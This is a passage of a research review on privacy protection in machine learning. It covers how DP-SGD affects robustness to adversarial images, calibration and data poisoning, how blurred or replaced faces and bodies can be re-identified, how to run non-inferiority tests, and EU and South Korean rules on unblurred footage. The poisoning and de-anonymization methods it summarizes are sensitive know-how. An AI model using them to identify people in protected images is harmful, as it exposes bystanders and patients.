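An attacker who has a copy of a network can use its gradients to calculate how to change each pixel of an image, rather than each weight, to increase the network's error. The attacker moves every pixel a small step in that direction, then repeats the process, limiting the total change so that the image looks almost the same.

Tursynbek and colleagues ran 40 such steps against their digit networks. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 10% of the range from black to white, the ordinary network was 80.4% accurate and the private one 60.9%. The private network's decision boundaries, where its answer changes from one digit to another, were also about 15% closer to the test images, so a smaller change could alter its answer.

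Xu and Chen's explanation is that the noise in DP-SGD leaves random patterns in the weights that are unrelated to the classes. Ordinary images rarely match these patterns, but an attacker can add a faint version of them to an image. In their analysis, the resulting error grows with the strength of the noise, the size of the input and the square root of the number of training steps.

Tursynbek and colleagues also found an apparent exception. When they raised the clipping limit far above its usual value, the private network became more resistant to strong one-step attacks, which suggested that a developer might get both privacy and resistance.

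Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, tested this with a second kind of attack. The boundary attack does not use gradients. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, checking that the answer stays wrong. The table shows how often it succeeded with a small change to the image. "Custom" is a network design similar to one that had shown the apparent benefit:

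| Training | LeNet | Custom |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| Noise 1.3, clipping limit 1 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| Noise 1.3, clipping limit 10 | 57.2% | 86.9% |
| Noise 2, clipping limit 10 | 65.2% | 98.3% |

The boundary attack fooled the custom network in the last row 98% of the time. The network had looked unusually strong because the gradient attack stopped improving after about ten steps and never fooled it on every image. Boenisch and colleagues found that private networks had more gradients equal to zero than ordinary ones, and that the rest were often extremely large. An attacker who follows such gradients gets stuck even though a small change to the image would fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it is a reason to doubt any claim of resistance based only on gradient attacks.

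The noise level alone determines the privacy guarantee here, so the two rows with noise 1.3 are equally private. Raising the clipping limit from 1 to 10 quadrupled the attack's success on the custom network, so most of the lost resistance came from a training setting, not from privacy itself. With a limit of 1 and a larger permitted change to the image, the attack fooled the private custom network less often than the ordinary one (71% of the time against 83%).

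Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, make the strongest case that private networks can resist attacks. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 with eight learning rates and did the same without privacy, using a different range of rates. The outcome depended on whether they chose the learning rate for accuracy on normal images or on altered ones:

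| Training | Learning rate chosen for | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Normal images | 94.6 | 55.9 |
| No privacy | Altered images | 94.3 | 79.6 |
| DP-SGD | Normal images | 92.7 | 27.0 |
| DP-SGD | Altered images | 89.5 | 81.0 |

Most developers tune for ordinary accuracy, which would give them a private network about half as accurate on altered images as the non-private one. With the learning rate chosen for resistance to attack, the private network is 1.5 points ahead on altered images but almost five points behind on normal ones. Bu and Zhang also report leads of 9 and 16 points against stronger attacks. The attack in the table follows gradients, so these figures alone can't rule out gradient masking.

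They also give a theoretical reason why clipping could help. When a linear classifier is trained normally on two classes, one of which varies much more than the other, examples from the more variable class have larger gradients. These gradients pull the decision boundary towards the position with the fewest errors on normal inputs. Clipping gradients to a small limit gives every example the same pull, which moves the boundary, and they prove that the new position can be the most resistant one for some strength of attack. The proof covers only linear classifiers, so it shows that privacy need not reduce resistance, but not that it usually increases it.

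The usual remedy for weak resistance to altered inputs is adversarial training, which adds such inputs to the training data with their correct labels. But it weakens privacy. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a test of six defences, all of which made membership inference easier. Combining adversarial training with DP-SGD also uses more of the privacy budget, because each record appears in several altered versions that the developer has to account for. The same paper presents a rise from 19% to 95% as an effect of DP-SGD on membership inference, but Boenisch and colleagues report those figures as success rates of the boundary attack.

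### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 X-rays an 80% chance of pneumonia, about 80 of them should show pneumonia. A doctor who relies on the stated confidence may skip a second look when the classifier is wrong but reports high confidence.

The common measure is expected calibration error, for which zero is a perfect score. Researchers sort the predictions into bands by stated probability and, in each band, compare the average stated probability with the share of cases that really were positive. They then average the differences, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

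*A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (2022) found that private training made calibration much worse. On Food101, a set of food photographs, the private classifier's accuracy was within 7% of the ordinary one's, but its calibration error was more than four times as large. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell by about 6% and calibration error was about 4.3 times as large.

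The researchers reduced this problem by rescaling the models' confidence after training, using methods that are also differentially private. Calibration improved on all the datasets they tried, with only a marginal loss of accuracy.

In the chest X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, calibration error was instead lower with privacy. With ordinary chest X-ray weights, it fell from 17.2 without privacy to 8.4 at ε ≤ 1. With ImageNet weights, it fell from 16.7 to 7.5.

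The training method may explain why the private classifiers were better calibrated. The researchers gave positive cases extra weight so that the network would not ignore rare findings. In the Vietnamese collection, only 51 of the 12,000 training X-rays showed collapsed lung tissue, so each of them counted about 234 times as much as a negative one. Such weights push the predicted probabilities of rare findings far too high. DP-SGD probably cancels much of this effect, because it clips every gradient to the same maximum length. If so, a hospital that trained without such weights might see no calibration benefit from DP-SGD.

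Good calibration is also not enough for safety. A classifier that gave every patient the average rate of pneumonia would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. In the chest X-ray study, the classifier with the lowest calibration error at ε ≤ 1 was trained from random weights and did little better than chance.

### Overfitting and poisoned data

Differential privacy can also improve reliability by limiting overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does much worse on new ones. If no single record can change the network much, its performance on a record cannot depend heavily on whether that record was in the training data. It follows from the definition of differential privacy that, on average, the error rate on new records is at most about e^ε times the error rate on training records, plus δ. At ε = 1, a classifier that gets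 4% of its training X-rays wrong should get at most about 11% of new ones wrong. At ε = 8, the limit for the same classifier is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

This limit applies only to new records from the same source, so it doesn't cover a new hospital. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues credit reduced overfitting for their private classifiers' good results at other hospitals. In the later study, privacy narrowed the gap between familiar and new hospitals by 1.2 points with chest X-ray weights, but only because performance fell more at the familiar hospital than at the new ones. Xu and Chen cite other theoretical work from 2026 in which the noise improves performance on new data when inputs have very many dimensions.

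The limit on each record's influence should also help against poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. For example, an attacker might add street photographs in which pedestrians with yellow umbrellas are unlabeled, so that a detector learns to ignore anyone carrying one. If training on clean data had a 1% chance of producing this fault, then at ε = 1 one poisoned photograph could raise the chance to at most 2.7%, and three could raise it to at most about 20% (plus small allowances for δ). The formula sets no limit for five photographs at ε = 1, or for even one at ε = 8.

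In practice, clipping and noise may protect against more poisoned records than the formula guarantees. Two earlier results give a rough idea of how many. Ramesh and colleagues' privately trained GPT-2 could not learn invented facts that appeared 60 times per pass, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private digit network still learned to recognize most 8s from 500 examples, about 1% of its data. An attacker with a few dozen records might therefore fail, while one with 1% of the data might well succeed. Neither experiment involved an attacker, who would choose the most effective examples.

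This protection and the harm to small groups have the same cause. DP-SGD does not distinguish 20 poisoned X-rays from 20 X-rays of a rare tumour, so it suppresses the influence of both. Tursynbek and colleagues describe a method that uses this effect to find records that may be poisoned. It trains a private network on all the data and flags the records on which the network's error stays high. In a hospital, it would probably also flag patients with the rarest conditions, so someone would have to check each record before deleting it.

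### Blurred and synthetic images in new conditions

There is much less evidence on how models trained on blurred or replaced faces and bodies perform in unfamiliar conditions. The main experiments tested each model on images from the same dataset it was trained on (Cityscapes, BDD100K, COCO or Zenseact's collection). Cityscapes uses different cities for training and validation, but its images show daytime streets in fairly good weather, mostly in Germany. Zenseact's images cover much more varied weather and light, but the scores above are averages across those conditions.

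These tests don't show whether hiding faces affects detection more when conditions change. A detector can rely on the rest of the body by day, but at night a person in dark clothes may be almost invisible except for the face and hands. A detector trained on blurred faces could miss this person while one trained on the original images finds them. If most of the test scenes were in daytime, the average detection score would hardly change.

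Replacing bodies with generated ones adds another risk. Familiar scenery and camera angles can partly make up for the generator's flaws when a detector is tested on the dataset it trained on, but the detector may not have that help in a new city with a different camera.

Wholly synthetic data have had harder tests, because models trained in simulators must work in the real world and several medical experiments tested models on data from outside hospitals. The results differ widely. A classifier trained on Moroianu and colleagues' synthetic X-rays did slightly worse than one trained on real X-rays when tested on images from Boston, but better on images from Spain. Training on Thalhammer and colleagues' synthetic CT slices reduced accuracy far more at an outside hospital than on the original dataset, so a small loss on familiar data doesn't guarantee a small loss elsewhere.

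For driving, the missing comparison needs little new work. Zenseact could score its existing detectors separately on night scenes, rain scenes and partly hidden pedestrians. Testing them on original images from another company's cars would show whether the result holds for a different camera and city.

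## How much privacy does the cost buy?

A loss of accuracy is worth accepting only if anonymization protects people's privacy, and most of the training experiments so far measured only the loss. They show how many pedestrians a detector finds after training on blurred faces, but not how many of the blurred people someone could still identify. Comparing methods by accuracy alone would favor leaving every face untouched.

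Researchers measure how well anonymization protects privacy by trying to re-identify people. In a typical test, recognition software receives a picture of a person and ranks a gallery of other pictures by similarity. The rank-1 rate is how often the top-ranked picture shows the same person.

### Recognizing a hidden face

McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) showed early on, in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, that software can recognize faces that people can't. They took photographs of 530 celebrities and replaced every square of 16 by 16 pixels with its average colour, which turned each face into a grid of 14 by 14 blocks. They trained an ordinary neural network on about 60,700 of these pixelated photographs, labelled with names. It identified the right celebrity in 57.6% of new pixelated photographs, compared with 0.2% for random guessing and 75.5% when they trained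 and tested it on clear photographs.

The researchers also ran photographs of 40 people through YouTube's face-blurring feature. They couldn't identify anyone by eye, but their network identified the person correctly 57.8% of the time. This attack needs clear, labelled photographs of everyone who might appear. A social network has those for its users, but someone curious about a stranger in a driving dataset usually doesn't.

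Mahloujifar and colleagues attacked blur without a list of candidates. An attacker who knows which software blurred a picture can search for a clear picture that looks the same once blurred. The attacker starts with random noise, blurs it, compares it with the published picture and adjusts the pixels to reduce the difference, repeating this thousands of times. To avoid identifying real people, the researchers tested this on number plates. Plate-reading software got 35% of the characters right under a light blur and 88% after the researchers reversed it. Under a heavier blur, accuracy rose from 26% to 60%.

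The attack failed on plates reduced to 4 by 4 blocks, where the reader scored 24.6% both before and after it. Blur spreads detail over neighbouring pixels, and software can often recover it from them. Averaging a large block discards the detail, so many different plates would produce the same blocks.

Replacing each face with its average colour protects privacy better than blurring it, and did not reduce accuracy more. A network trained on ImageNet scored 75.9% with original images, 75.0% with blurred faces and 75.4% with averaged faces. The difference between the two methods may be due to chance, but developers who blur bystanders' faces seem to gain no accuracy by choosing the weaker method.

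Many published privacy tests are too easy to pass. According to *A False Sense of Privacy* (2023), most use recognition software trained only on clear faces. Such software would fail to recognize a face that had been cut into blocks and shuffled in a fixed order, so the method would look safe even though an attacker could learn the order. *Fantômas* (2022) therefore recommends training a network on pairs of clear and anonymized pictures to undo the anonymization. *SEBA* (2024) cites research that found most face anonymization methods to be at least partly reversible.

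Some methods fail even the easy test of stopping recognition programs from matching an anonymized face to its original. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, applied 12 methods to about 100,000 faces and ran three modern recognition programs on the results. They set the programs so that they would wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Three methods prevented a match with the original for 93% to 96% of faces, seven for at most 27%, and two for none.

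One of the three successful methods, CIAGAN, produced faces that were poor training material in Klomp and colleagues' experiment. The other two add patterns designed to confuse recognition software. Wei and colleagues did not test DeepPrivacy, which had produced the best replacement faces for training, and they conclude that earlier privacy claims often rest on a single, outdated recognition program.

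### Recognizing the rest of the person

Hiding faces does little against software that matches whole bodies. In *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020), Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues blurred the faces in five collections of surveillance images and ran six recognition models on them. The average rank-1 rate fell from 66.7% to 65.5%, and recovered to 66.3% after the models trained on blurred faces. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) also reports only a marginal drop. Dietlmeier and colleagues present their result as good news because it lets them share collections of surveillance images without harming research, but it also means that blurring gave the people in the images almost no protection from this kind of matching.

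These systems rely heavily on clothes, so the protection depends on what other pictures the attacker has. Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, tested this on personal photographs from Flickr. Their software had about ten labelled photographs of each person and used the head, body and scene to name people in new ones:

| New photographs | Head visible | Head blurred | Head blacked out | Always guessing the most common person |
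|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same event | 91.5% | 86.7% | 80.9% | 1.0% |
| Different day | 47.4% | 28.8% | 14.7% | 4.7% |

Someone with shop camera footage from the same street on the same day would be in a position like the one in the first row, while someone with only old holiday photographs would be closer to the second.

Blurring the whole body protects privacy more, but less than tests with software trained only on clear pictures suggest. Zhang, Ye and Yang (2022), in *Learnable Privacy-Preserving Anonymization for Pedestrian Images*, blurred entire pictures of pedestrians from Market-1501, a surveillance collection. Software trained only on clear pictures had a rank-1 rate of 20.6%, meaning its top match was the right person in 20.6% of searches. Software that had also trained on blurred pictures reached 67.3%, compared with 95.7% on clear ones. On a larger collection, the retrained software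 reached only 15.2%. Volunteers given two blurred pictures correctly judged whether they showed the same person 82% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Hukkelås and Lindseth's detector found almost no pedestrians after training on blurred bodies. The two studies used different blur strengths, but together they suggest that blurring bodies can ruin a detector's performance and still leave many people identifiable.

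Video can also identify people by the way they walk. *GaitProtector* (2026) reports that this is possible even when only their silhouettes are visible, so painting every body grey would not hide them completely. Joint positions alone can be enough. In *MIRAGE* (2026), software identified people from 75.9% of clips of moving skeletons before protection and about 10% after. Protection worked much less well for some people than for others. One recognition model identified the most exposed person in 43.9% of protected clips, while no model identified the median person in more than 2.2%.

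Body replacement that copies a person's pose will therefore copy some of the gait. *StablePrivacy* (Bharadwaj, Danier et al., 2026) replaced people in video using a diffusion model, which about halved the rank-1 rate for gait recognition. The paper also trained a model that outlines and tracks objects in video. Its person AP on original videos was 44.2 after training on originals, 34.8 after training on videos anonymized with the paper's method, and 34.4 after training on videos anonymized with DeepPrivacy2. In this comparison, the paper's method hid gait better than DeepPrivacy2 without lowering accuracy more.

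The method deliberately keeps some of the original's structure and texture, including the rough type and colour of the clothes. This made the videos much more useful for training software that recognizes people. Clothing colour matters less for detecting pedestrians, so the developer of a pedestrian detector might be able to hide more with little further loss of performance.

### A test on driving footage

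Buettner and colleagues measured both coverage and re-identification on street scenes in November 2026. Their tool, FM-ANONYMIZE, combines existing models without further training:

1. SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, looks for people, faces and vehicles in the full image and in two overlapping sections of it.
2. The software zooms in on each vehicle and prompts SAM 3 again for number plates and occupants.
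3. SAM 3D Body fits a three-dimensional body to each person and estimates which way the head points. If the head is turned more than 130° away from the camera, the software leaves it alone, because only the back is visible.
4. For other heads, the software projects the three-dimensional head onto the image and blurs that area from hair to chin. It fills number plates with solid white.
5. As an option, the image generator Stable Diffusion paints an artificial head over the blur, following the estimated head direction and the positions of the facial features and shoulders.

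Separate prompts for faces catch people whose bodies are mostly hidden. By default, the software skips faces it estimates to be smaller than 8 by 8 pixels.

The researchers compared the blurring version with four free programs on PP4AV, a public set of 3,203 driving images with 3,597 faces and 7,787 number plates. They counted a face or plate as protected if the software covered at least 80% of its labelled box, and as found if the covered area overlapped the box to a lesser degree. All programs ran at their default settings:

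| Tool | Faces protected | Faces found | Plates protected | Plates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-ANONYMIZE | 97.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 97.9% |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 82.1% | 99.1% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| deface | 15.9% | 84.8% | faces only | faces only |
| Autoware anonymizer | 2.7% | 38.9% | 34.5% | 72.3% |
| EgoBlur | 1.7% | 20.8% | 13.0% | 15.9% |

The face scores exaggerate the gap. PP4AV's labels enclose the whole head, so a program that covers only the face can fall short of 80% coverage, even though the researchers enlarged every program's boxes to compensate. On the researchers' own recordings, where the labels mark visible faces, deface protected 96.6% and FM-ANONYMIZE 97.1%. FM-ANONYMIZE's lead on plates is better supported. It protected 93.4% on those recordings, against 73.0% for UrbanAnonymizer. But on PP4AV it also painted over 7,333 areas that were not plates, seven times as many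 as UrbanAnonymizer.

For the re-identification test, they gave ArcFace, the face-recognition program, 1,136 protected faces from PP4AV and a gallery of the same faces in the original images. They also reproduced LDFA, Klemp and colleagues' method of replacing faces by diffusion. The last two columns measure how well an existing model still locates people's joints and facial points:

| Treatment | Faces matched to their originals | Keypoint AP, whole body | Keypoint AP, head only |
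|---|---|---|---|
| FM-ANONYMIZE, blurred | 3.3% | 39.9 | 11.7 |
| FM-ANONYMIZE, replaced | 6.4% | 68.3 | 54.2 |
| LDFA, reproduced | 78.5% | 89.7 | 83.4 |

Blur strength mattered a great deal, since ArcFace matched 57.0% of faces under a light blur. LDFA preserved the most detail and hid the fewest people. Its face detector missed 143 faces, and ArcFace matched 75.5% of the faces LDFA replaced. The accuracy loss that Klemp and colleagues found after training on LDFA's faces may therefore be small partly because so much of the original faces remained.

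Some of these matches probably came from the surroundings, because each crop included a margin around the face and the gallery held the same moment from the original footage. Buettner and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 118 faces from their own recordings, using clear crops from five frames later. ArcFace matched 2.5% of the blurred faces, 6.8% of the replaced ones and only 18.6% of the untouched ones. Because the faces were so small, this test gives little evidence of how well blurring or replacement would protect someone filmed at close range.

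The low match rates are a best case for privacy, because the tests did not cover recognition from clothes and surroundings, or software trained to undo the blur. McPherson and colleagues recognized people by training software on obfuscated faces, and Oh and colleagues did so by using the body and scene.

The keypoint scores of 68.3 and 39.9 measure agreement with an existing model's output on the original images, not the effect of training on either version. When Hukkelås and Lindseth trained on everyday photographs, replacement also beat blurring, but by a much smaller margin.

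Keeping the pose seems to reduce privacy slightly. On Buettner and colleagues' own recordings, removing the pose guidance from the generator lowered the match rate from 6.2% to 4.4%, but it also lowered keypoint AP from 79.6 to 57.5.

### What differential privacy promises

All of these attackers start with a protected picture, whereas differential privacy is meant to defend against someone who has the trained model and wants to know whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

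Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance (odds of 1 to 1) that a patient's X-ray was in the training set. Leaving aside the small allowance δ, access to the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, they can rise to at most 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. At ε = 10, they can rise to about 22,000 to 1, or 99.995%.

Training at ε = 10 therefore guarantees almost no privacy. Real attacks may still perform poorly against such a model, because clipping and noise limit what it memorizes. But a hospital that relied on this would be trusting tests of existing attacks, as with blurred faces, and a better attack could succeed.

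In the chest X-ray study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, when the network had good starting weights, tightening the privacy budget from ε ≤ 9 to ε ≤ 1 lowered the attacker's maximum certainty from 99.99% to 73% and reduced AUROC by about one point.

Adding noise during training does not hide patients from people who have access to the records. In the usual arrangement, as Mahloujifar and colleagues describe it, a trusted party keeps the raw data unmodified and releases only the model. The hospital's staff, the contractors who label its X-rays and a thief who copies its server can therefore all see the original records.

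Applying the same guarantee to published photographs would be far harder, because the protected versions of any two people's faces would have to be almost indistinguishable. Mahloujifar and colleagues consider this stricter than necessary for hiding faces. They also point out that private release of whole datasets works well only in restricted settings, such as tabular data.

### Which technique stops which attacker

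The techniques protect against different people. In this table, "the dataset" means the data that the developer trains on or shares:

| Technique | Against someone who sees the dataset | Against someone who has only the model |
|---|---|---|
| Light blur on faces | Weak, because software can reverse it or learn to recognize blurred faces | The model never received clear faces, but it may have memorized clothes or places |
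| Flat colour or very coarse blocks on faces | Strong for the face, weak for the body and clothes | Same as for light blur |
| Replaced faces | Varies widely between generators, and weak for the body and clothes | Same as for light blur, if the generator removed the original face |
| Replaced bodies | Better, but pose and some of the gait remain | The model may have memorized the scene and any people the software missed |
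| Masked or pseudonymized text | Hides the names that the software finds, but the rest of a note may identify the patient | Weak, because membership inference can use the rest of the note |
| Synthetic data | Good for common cases, weaker for rare ones that the generator may copy | Depends on how much the generator copied |
| DP-SGD | None | Strong at ε = 1, almost no guarantee at ε = 10 |

When a carmaker sends footage to an outside labelling company, people there can see the pedestrians in it, and training the detector with DP-SGD would not prevent that. A hospital that keeps its notes in-house but publishes a classifier trained on them risks an attacker using the classifier to learn about its patients. Masking names in the notes would help little, since the attacker in Sarkar and colleagues' study could often tell which de-identified notes a classifier had been trained on.

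Some organizations face both privacy risks, such as a company that shares its street images and also releases the detector it trained on them. It could hide people in the images and then train with DP-SGD, but both protections would reduce the detector's performance, and no published study appears to have measured their combined effect on a pedestrian detector.

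## How can a team test its own case, and when may it use original data?

A developer can't predict from published experiments how much accuracy its own model will lose. Zenseact's detectors lost no measurable accuracy when the company hid faces, but a delivery robot films people from much closer. A developer in a different situation has to train one model on protected data and another on the originals, then compare them. It also needs permission to use the originals and a rule for deciding when the protected model is good enough.

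### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a detector trained on original images misses 5 of 100 pedestrians, and one trained on blurred images misses 10 of 100 others. Although the miss rate doubled, the difference isn't statistically significant, because chance could easily produce it in a test this small. The 90% confidence interval for the increase (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points, so blurring may do no harm or may triple the miss rate.

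A significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the two detectors are equally good. A small test rarely produces strong evidence, so a team that treats "no significant difference" as proof of safety is more likely to pass if it tests fewer people.

A non-inferiority test, or no-worse-than test, starts from the opposite assumption, that the protected model is worse by at least a fixed margin. The team has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption, so a test that is too small fails. Medical researchers use this kind of test to show that a gentler treatment is not much worse than the standard one.

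The same reasoning applies to some published results. On Cityscapes, blurring faces lowered the score of Hukkelås and Lindseth's network by 0.3 AP points, which could be chance. With three runs for each version, the true loss could be as large as about 0.8 points. On this evidence, a team could accept blurring if its margin were one AP point, but not if it were half a point. The 0.8-point estimate accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of test images.

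### Running the test

1. Before training anything, the team writes down the largest rise in miss rate it will accept. It also lists the groups and conditions it will check, such as wheelchair users, children, night and rain.
2. It trains several models on original data and several on protected data, perhaps five of each, starting from different random numbers. It gives both kinds the same number of attempts at finding good settings.
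3. It sets each model's confidence cut-off on separate images so that all the models raise equally many false alarms, which makes their miss rates comparable.
4. It runs every model on the same original test images, because the cameras will film unprotected people, and records which models found each pedestrian.
5. It calculates the rise in miss rate and a 90% confidence interval, overall and for each group and condition.
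6. It concludes "no worse" only where the whole interval lies below the margin. If the whole interval lies above the margin, the protection costs too much. In every other case the test has not settled the question.

Choosing the margin is a safety decision. If the miss rate is 5%, a margin of one percentage point permits one more missed pedestrian in every 100, which is 20% more misses. That may be tolerable if the car usually detects the person in the next frame, but not if the misses last until it is too late to brake. A team that picks the margin after seeing the results can always choose one that its detector passes.

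The table shows three invented tests with a one-point margin, in which the two models disagree about roughly 3% of the pedestrians:

| Pedestrians tested | Missed, original data | Missed, protected data | Rise in miss rate | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 53 | 0.3 points | −0.6 to 1.2 | Not settled |
| 6,000 | 300 | 318 | 0.3 points | −0.1 to 0.7 | No worse |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 2,700 | 0.4 points | 0.3 to 0.5 | No worse |

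In the last test, the loss is statistically significant but smaller than the maximum the team had agreed to accept. If the team had relied on a significance test, it would have rejected this detector and accepted the one in the top row.

These intervals treat the two models as fixed, so they leave out differences between training runs. With several runs, the team can include those differences by bootstrapping. Software repeatedly draws recordings and runs at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rise each time. The middle 90% of the results form the interval. If the runs differ a lot, testing on more pedestrians won't narrow the interval much, and the team has to train more models to do so.

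### How many pedestrians the test needs

If the team tests the two models on separate sets of pedestrians, each set needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2p(1 − p) / m²

people, where p is the miss rate and m is the margin. The number 1.645 comes from allowing a 5% chance of passing a method whose true loss equals the margin. The number 0.842 comes from wanting an 80% chance (the test's power) of passing a method that does no harm. With a 5% miss rate and a one-point margin, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0001, or about 5,900 pedestrians in each set.

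To test a group that makes up 2% of pedestrians, the team needs 5,900 people from that group in each set. If it films whoever happens to pass, it needs about 294,000 pedestrians in each set to get them.

Using the same images for both models lowers the number considerably. Most pedestrians are easy for both models or hard for both, and only those whom one model finds and the other misses affect the difference. The formula becomes 6.18 × d / m², where d is the share of pedestrians on whom the models disagree. The team can estimate d from a small trial run. If it is 3%:

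| Design | Pedestrians needed | Needed in all to include enough of a 2% group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test sets, one-point margin | 5,900 in each | 294,000 in each |
| Same images, one-point margin | 1,900 | 93,000 |
| Same images, two-point margin | 460 | 23,000 |

The two-point margin requires fewer test examples, but it allows the miss rate to rise from 5% to 7%. Using it only for small groups would mean accepting more harm to them because they are harder to sample. It is usually better to seek out and film 1,900 wheelchair users than to film 93,000 passers-by to find that many.

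Counting each video frame as a separate sample makes a test look larger than it is. If the same pedestrian appears in ten frames and the errors in those frames have a correlation of 0.5, the ten frames provide about as much information as two separate people would. Bootstrapping whole recordings instead of single frames accounts for this correlation.

Checking many groups also raises the number of people needed. Suppose a method is harmless and the team checks ten groups, each with 80% power. If the results are independent, the method passes in all ten only 11% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing everywhere, each group needs slightly more than twice as many people. A team that can't find enough people for a group should report that group's result as unsettled, because merging it into a larger group would hide the gap in the evidence.

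### Keeping the originals safe

The team anonymizes its data to avoid holding images of recognizable people, but the comparison needs original images to train the baseline and test both models. Training may take 100,000 images, while the test set can be much smaller, so the team can handle the training and test images separately.

Restricted storage is suitable for the test set. The team encrypts it, keeps it apart from the training data, gives access only to a few named people and logs every use. This limits who can see the pedestrians but doesn't make the images anonymous.

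A short retention period suits the training images. Soon after filming, the team makes the protected copy, trains models on both versions, runs the test and deletes the originals. It can keep a table of which models found each pedestrian, the person's distance and the weather, but no pictures. It should also delete the baseline models, which were trained on the originals and may have memorized people. The drawback is that next year's protected model will have no baseline trained on the same footage, so the team has to film again.

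A team can keep a test set for longer if the people in it consent. But volunteers who know about the camera may behave differently from ordinary pedestrians, and some may later withdraw. Consent from 2,000 volunteers also doesn't supply the original images needed to train a baseline. Without a baseline, the team can still test whether the model trained on anonymized data has a miss rate below a fixed ceiling. It takes roughly 3,000 pedestrians to show that a true miss rate of 5% is below 6%. But this test doesn't measure how much anonymization affects the miss rate, because a detector trained on the original images might have missed only 3%.

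A developer can train on original data without moving it by using a secure site. The hospital or carmaker keeps the data on its own machines, the developer sends in its training code, and only the scores leave. The developer's engineers have to go to the site to look at the pedestrians their model missed, which slows their work. If the developer also takes away the trained model, the arrangement no longer protects the people in the data from attacks on the model.

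### What European law allows

The GDPR allows a company to use unblurred footage only if it has a legal ground. Drivers can't ask every passer-by for consent, so a carmaker would normally rely on its "legitimate interests". It must show that it has a genuine purpose, that it needs the footage for that purpose, and that the interests of the people filmed don't outweigh its own. It must also inform people, keep the footage no longer than necessary, and assess the risks before any large-scale monitoring of public places.

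For example, CARIAD's *비디오 데이터 기록에 대한 개인 정보 보호 정책* (2024), a Korean-language privacy notice from Volkswagen's software company, states that test cars film mainly on public roads and that the company stores the recordings in a secure database to develop driver-assistance systems.

The no-worse-than test also matters legally, because the GDPR limits companies to the personal data they need. If a detector trained on blurred faces performs no worse, a company will struggle to justify training on unblurred ones. If the test finds a real loss in detecting pedestrians at night, the company has a specific reason to keep the original recordings of them.

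A team needs further permission to check subgroups. A note that a pedestrian uses a wheelchair is health data, and a label for skin tone may reveal racial origin. The GDPR forbids using such sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception that let makers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if anonymous or synthetic data were not enough. They had to restrict access, keep the data from outsiders and delete them after correcting the bias.

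In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the EU document. In January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommended that such use remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, according to The National Law Review. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The extended permission applies when the data are strictly necessary for detecting and reducing bias, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A developer may therefore label skin tone to compare miss rates, but the permission doesn't cover training on clear faces just to raise average accuracy.

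In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the bias permission is in Article 4a. Apart from that article and Article 59, the Act leaves the GDPR unchanged. Article 59 lets developers in a regulatory sandbox, a trial supervised by a regulator, reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve an important public interest, such as health or transport safety, and anonymous or synthetic data must not be enough. Developers must work in an isolated environment and delete the data afterwards.

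These rules fit a hospital's diagnostic classifier better than a car's pedestrian detector. The AI Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate EU laws on vehicle approval, so a carmaker can't assume that either article covers its system.

### South Korea's exemptions for unblurred video

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), has let selected companies train on original street video. It normally requires developers to pseudonymize footage of strangers in public places, for example by pixelating faces, according to an October 2024 PIPC guide described in The Asia Business Daily's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI*. Under the guide, developers may use originals only if their research can't be done without them, and only in a regulatory sandbox with all of the commission's safeguards.

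At a July 2024 briefing, the PIPC said it was relaxing the rule because a self-driving car must quickly recognize where pedestrians are looking and from which direction they are entering the road. The industry had also complained that footage with hidden faces was much less useful. The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Commission to Ease Autonomous Driving Research Restrictions* lists four companies that already had exemptions: Neubility, Woowa Brothers, 42dot and Kakao Mobility.

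Neubility received a further exemption for its delivery robots in May 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Delivery Robots to Train With Unaltered Footage, Boosting Autonomous Driving Safety* reports that pixelated video had made it hard for robots to identify pedestrians and obstacles in complex city streets. The committee that granted the exemption expected it to make driving more precise, improve safety and help the industry grow.

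The argument about gaze is plausible but untested, since no experiment described above trained a model on anonymized street video to read pedestrians' gaze and then tested it on original video. The claim that hiding faces makes pedestrians hard to detect has weaker support, because the street-scene tests found little or no loss in detection, at least for pedestrians who were not close to the camera.

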